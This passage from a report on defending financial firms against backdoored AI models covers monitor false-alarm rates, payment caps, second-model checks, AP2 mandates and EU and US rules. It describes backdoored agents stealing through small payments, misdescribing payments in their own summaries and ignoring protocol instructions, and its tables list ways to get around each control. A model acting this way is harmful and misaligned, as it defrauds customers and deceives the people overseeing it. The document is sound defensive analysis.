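10,000 × 0.0173 = 173

legitimate transfers for review each day. At five minutes each, that is about 14 hours of work, or two full-time analysts. The next table applies other published rates to the same firm. None comes from payments, so the table shows only how sensitive the workload is to the rate.

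| Source of the rate | False alarms | Transfers held per day | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SilentCall monitor, GPT-5 nano as judge | 0.67% | 67 | 6 hours |
| SilentCall monitor, recommended version | 1.73% | 173 | 14 hours |
| SilentCall classifier alone | 16.35% | 1,635 | 136 hours |
| ReAgent, worst shopping result | 24% | 2,400 | 200 hours |

If one malicious transfer arrives that day and the monitor flags it, it will be one of 174 in the queue. An analyst who has already cleared dozens of harmless transfers may clear the malicious one too.

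Even an imperfect monitor can greatly reduce the loss, because catching one attempt may expose the backdoor. Take the earlier example of $5,000 thefts that each have a 50% chance of exposing the backdoor. If the monitor stops a share c of attempts and the analyst recognises what happened, the expected number of completed thefts is

(1 − c) / (0.5 + 0.5c)

The expected loss falls from $10,000 to about $3,300 if c = 0.5, and to about $530 if c = 0.9. The firm loses most of this benefit if an analyst assumes the payment was a simple mistake, cancels it and leaves the agent running.

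### Limits on amounts, recipients and approvals

Limits on payments work even if the firm knows nothing about the trigger. Let n be the number of payments the attacker can trigger in a day, C the cap on each payment, D the daily limit, and T the number of days before the firm stops the agent. The most the firm can lose is

T × (n · C or D, whichever is smaller)

In this invented example, the account holds $2 million, the attacker can trigger 40 payments a day, and the firm takes three days to notice. Each row adds a control to those above it.

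| Control added | Largest loss | How an attacker could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000,000 | – |
| Cap of $5,000 per payment | $600,000 | Make many payments |
| Daily limit of $50,000 | $150,000 | Continue for several days |
| Second approver for payments above $1,000 | $120,000 | Keep each payment at $1,000 |
| Approved recipients only | $0 to an unlisted account | Become an approved supplier, or work with one |

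The second approver saves little in this example because the attacker splits the money into small payments. The firm could instead require approval once a recipient has received $1,000 in a week. If the attacker sent forty payments to one account, every payment after the first would then need approval.

An approver also needs evidence that the agent did not write, because the agent's summary may misdescribe the payment. The approver should see the recipient, the amount and the original invoice, and confirm an unusual request with the customer through another channel. If the second approver is another AI model, it needs a different base model for the same reason as the judge.

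The firm has to enforce these limits in ordinary software that the agent can't change. They should apply to the account, not just to the agent's program, in case an attacker has stolen the login. The firm must also prevent the agent from adding names to the list of approved recipients.

Mao and colleagues recommend giving an agent permissions for one narrow task instead of standing access to a whole account. They note that it is hard to set limits tight enough to prevent large thefts without blocking legitimate work. A firm might therefore let an agent that handles electricity bills pay only listed utility companies, up to a limit based on previous bills.

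A fraud model makes no payments itself, but the bank can limit the effect of its answers. For example, the bank could hold every large first payment from a new account for 24 hours, whatever the model's answer. This rule would delay the transfers in the running example, and the two-letter string would have no effect on it.

### Payloads that stay within the limits

These limits do little against a payload that makes many slightly bad decisions. A loan to an applicant who should have been refused can be well below the bank's maximum. A trade at a poor price can still be of normal size, with an approved dealer and a valid order. Limits also don't stop a model from refusing good borrowers, and a leak of client data may involve no payment.

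Mao and colleagues describe a related problem, in which every agent can act within its authority while their combined trades crash the market. They suggest controls on whole portfolios and markets. For a single firm, a limit on total trading losses would eventually stop a biased agent, but losses from ordinary bad luck could reach the limit first.

To find a small bias, the firm needs something to compare the model's decisions with. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes two such comparisons: with other models, and with what later happened. The guidance is about ordinary errors, but both methods could also reveal a backdoor.

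**A second model.** Suppose a bank runs 10,000 loan applications through its main model and an independent second model. Without a trigger, the main model would approve 400 that the second rejects. A trigger phrase in 50 other applications makes the main model approve those too, while the second rejects them. The bank can't conclude much from the total of 450, because it doesn't know how many disagreements to expect.

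The phrase appears in 0.5% of all applications but in 11% of the disagreements. If the bank checks thousands of phrases, some will stand out by chance, so it should remove the phrase from the disputed applications that contain it and run them again. If the main model now rejects most of them, the phrase caused the approvals.

A second model helps only if it doesn't have the same backdoor. It needs a different base model and training data from a different source, because two models fine-tuned on the same poisoned records could learn the same trigger. An older statistical model that uses only income, debts and repayment history may be a good choice. It can't respond to a trigger phrase in text it doesn't use, although its decisions will be less accurate if that text contains useful information.

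Models without backdoors also disagree, sometimes often. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether CleanGen's token-by-token comparison with a second model could flag suspicious inputs. On one set of common-sense questions, it wrongly flagged an average of 54% of clean inputs. They suspect the two models differed too much in size and training. Comparing final loan decisions should be less sensitive to wording than comparing tokens, but the bank would still have to measure how often the models normally disagree.

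**Results.** In trading, a good benchmark can reveal a bias much sooner. Comparing each price with an independent market price might cut the variation in the earlier example from $100 to $10 per trade. With an average loss of $0.50 per trade, the bias would then stand out after

(2 × 10 / 0.5)² = 1,600

trades instead of 160,000. At 2,000 trades a day, the firm could notice within a day, after losing about $800 instead of $80,000. This doesn't help if the payload changes which shares the agent buys.

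A bank could detect wrongful loan refusals by approving a small random sample of the applicants its model rejects and seeing whether they repay, although some will default.

For fraud screening, analysts could review a random 1% of the payments the model clears. If the model wrongly clears k payments, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

If a firm reviews a random 1% of decisions, the chance that it reviews at least one fraudulent decision reaches 95% when there are about 300 of them. Random review is therefore weak against a few large thefts but useful against a backdoor that works for months. The analyst must still recognise the fraud and notice that similar mistakes have something in common.

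### What signed mandates guarantee

When an agent shops for somebody, the merchant and the payment company need proof that the customer agreed. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, provides this proof through signed records called mandates. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, released in April 2026, treats the agent itself as a potential attacker, so in principle it covers an agent with a backdoor.

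If the customer is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The merchant signs a description of the basket and the price.
2. The agent prepares one mandate for the purchase and another for the payment. Both contain a hash, a short code computed from the merchant's signed description.
3. A trusted screen, which no language model may control, shows the details to the customer, who approves them.
4. The merchant and the payment companies check the signatures and hashes with ordinary code.

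If the customer will not be present for the purchase, they sign constraints in advance, such as a maximum price or a list of merchants. The agent later signs the purchase with its own key, and the other companies check that the purchase meets the constraints.

| What a backdoored agent might try | Do the checks stop it? |
|---|---|
| Change the basket or price after approval | Yes, because the hash no longer matches |
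| Exceed the agreed amount or use an unlisted merchant | Yes, if the constraints cover it |
| Use one advance approval for several purchases | Only if the other companies keep track |
| Propose looser constraints than the customer wanted | Only if the customer notices on the trusted screen |
| Choose a worse product within the constraints | No |

The limit in the third row depends on who enforces it. AP2 tells shopping agents not to present another advance approval until the previous one has been rejected, but a backdoored agent may ignore that instruction. The security requirements in *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) therefore include checks by the receiving companies, which must reject repeated purchases and keep track of any total budget.

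Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight as high-risk in at least one type of system. They demonstrated attacks covering all eight on their own test system because no complete public system was available. One high-risk threat is false information that reaches the agent before anyone signs. The agent then prepares a purchase the customer would not have wanted, but every signature is still valid.

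*Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of prompt injection against AP2, also distinguishes a correct signature from trustworthy information. Neither study tested a backdoor in the agent's weights. But a backdoor could distort the agent's choice in the same way, and the mandates would not record why the agent chose that product.

Suppose a customer authorises an agent to spend up to $200 on headphones from any of three shops. If the companies enforce that approval properly, a backdoored agent can't use it to send $5,000 to a stranger. But it can buy a poor pair for $199 if one of the three shops works with the attacker. The limit caps the loss at $200, but the customer may find it hard to dispute the purchase because the signed records show that it met the agreed terms.

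In the voice experiment, a trusted screen could have shown the customer the unexpected $5,000 transfer before it went through. This works only if the customer reads the screen and has not already given the agent broad authority to make transfers on its own.

### EU law on poisoned models and suppliers

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to protect them against outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, the measures must prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning (manipulated training data) and model poisoning (manipulated pre-trained components), either of which can introduce a backdoor. The article doesn't prescribe a test or detection rate, and because it refers to outsiders, its wording fits less well if the company selling the system planted the backdoor.

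Annex III's list of high-risk uses includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, such as the consumer loan model. It makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, such as the fraud model in the running example. The list doesn't include trading, payment agents or loans to companies, so Article 15 doesn't automatically apply to them.

The rules for these high-risk uses also do not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. Until then, a bank has no duty under Article 15 to protect a credit-scoring model against poisoning.

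The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025. It covers fraud, payment and trading systems as well as credit, and makes firms responsible for technology risks even when a supplier runs the system. Under Articles 28 and 30, firms must assess suppliers before signing a contract and keep a register of these contracts. For critical or important functions, they also need audit rights and a plan for leaving the supplier. A bank could use these powers to ask where a model came from and who has changed it.

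DORA doesn't mention poisoned models or require a search for triggers. A supplier can pass an audit of its access controls and still deliver weights containing a backdoor that came from someone else's web data. The contract rules offer little protection when a bank downloads a free model from an unknown publisher, because there may be no contract or continuing service. The bank must still manage the risk as part of managing its own systems, which includes testing and approving software changes.

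### US guidance on model risk

In April 2026, the main US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. Under the new guidance, banks should validate models, monitor their results and examine products from outside suppliers. Those practices could help expose a backdoor, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance. The Federal Reserve says banks should use their general risk management to choose controls for such systems.

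The guidance covers other AI models, so a bank may have to decide whether a language model that only returns "yes" or "no" counts as generative. The answer matters less because the guidance isn't enforceable, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of other laws. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced a planned request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI in its own bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

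On 4 November, the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for these systems. It lists data and model poisoning as threats, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026). It also suggests that examiners consider limits on an agent's permissions, human approval for important decisions, records of the agent's actions and ways to suspend it. The framework creates no new requirements, so it does not oblige banks to test for backdoors.

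Examiners may ask about these controls anyway. Reuters reported in October that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation were already questioning banks about their agents (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). They asked what limits the banks set, who approves the agents' actions, whether the banks can trace each decision, and how they would shut an agent down.
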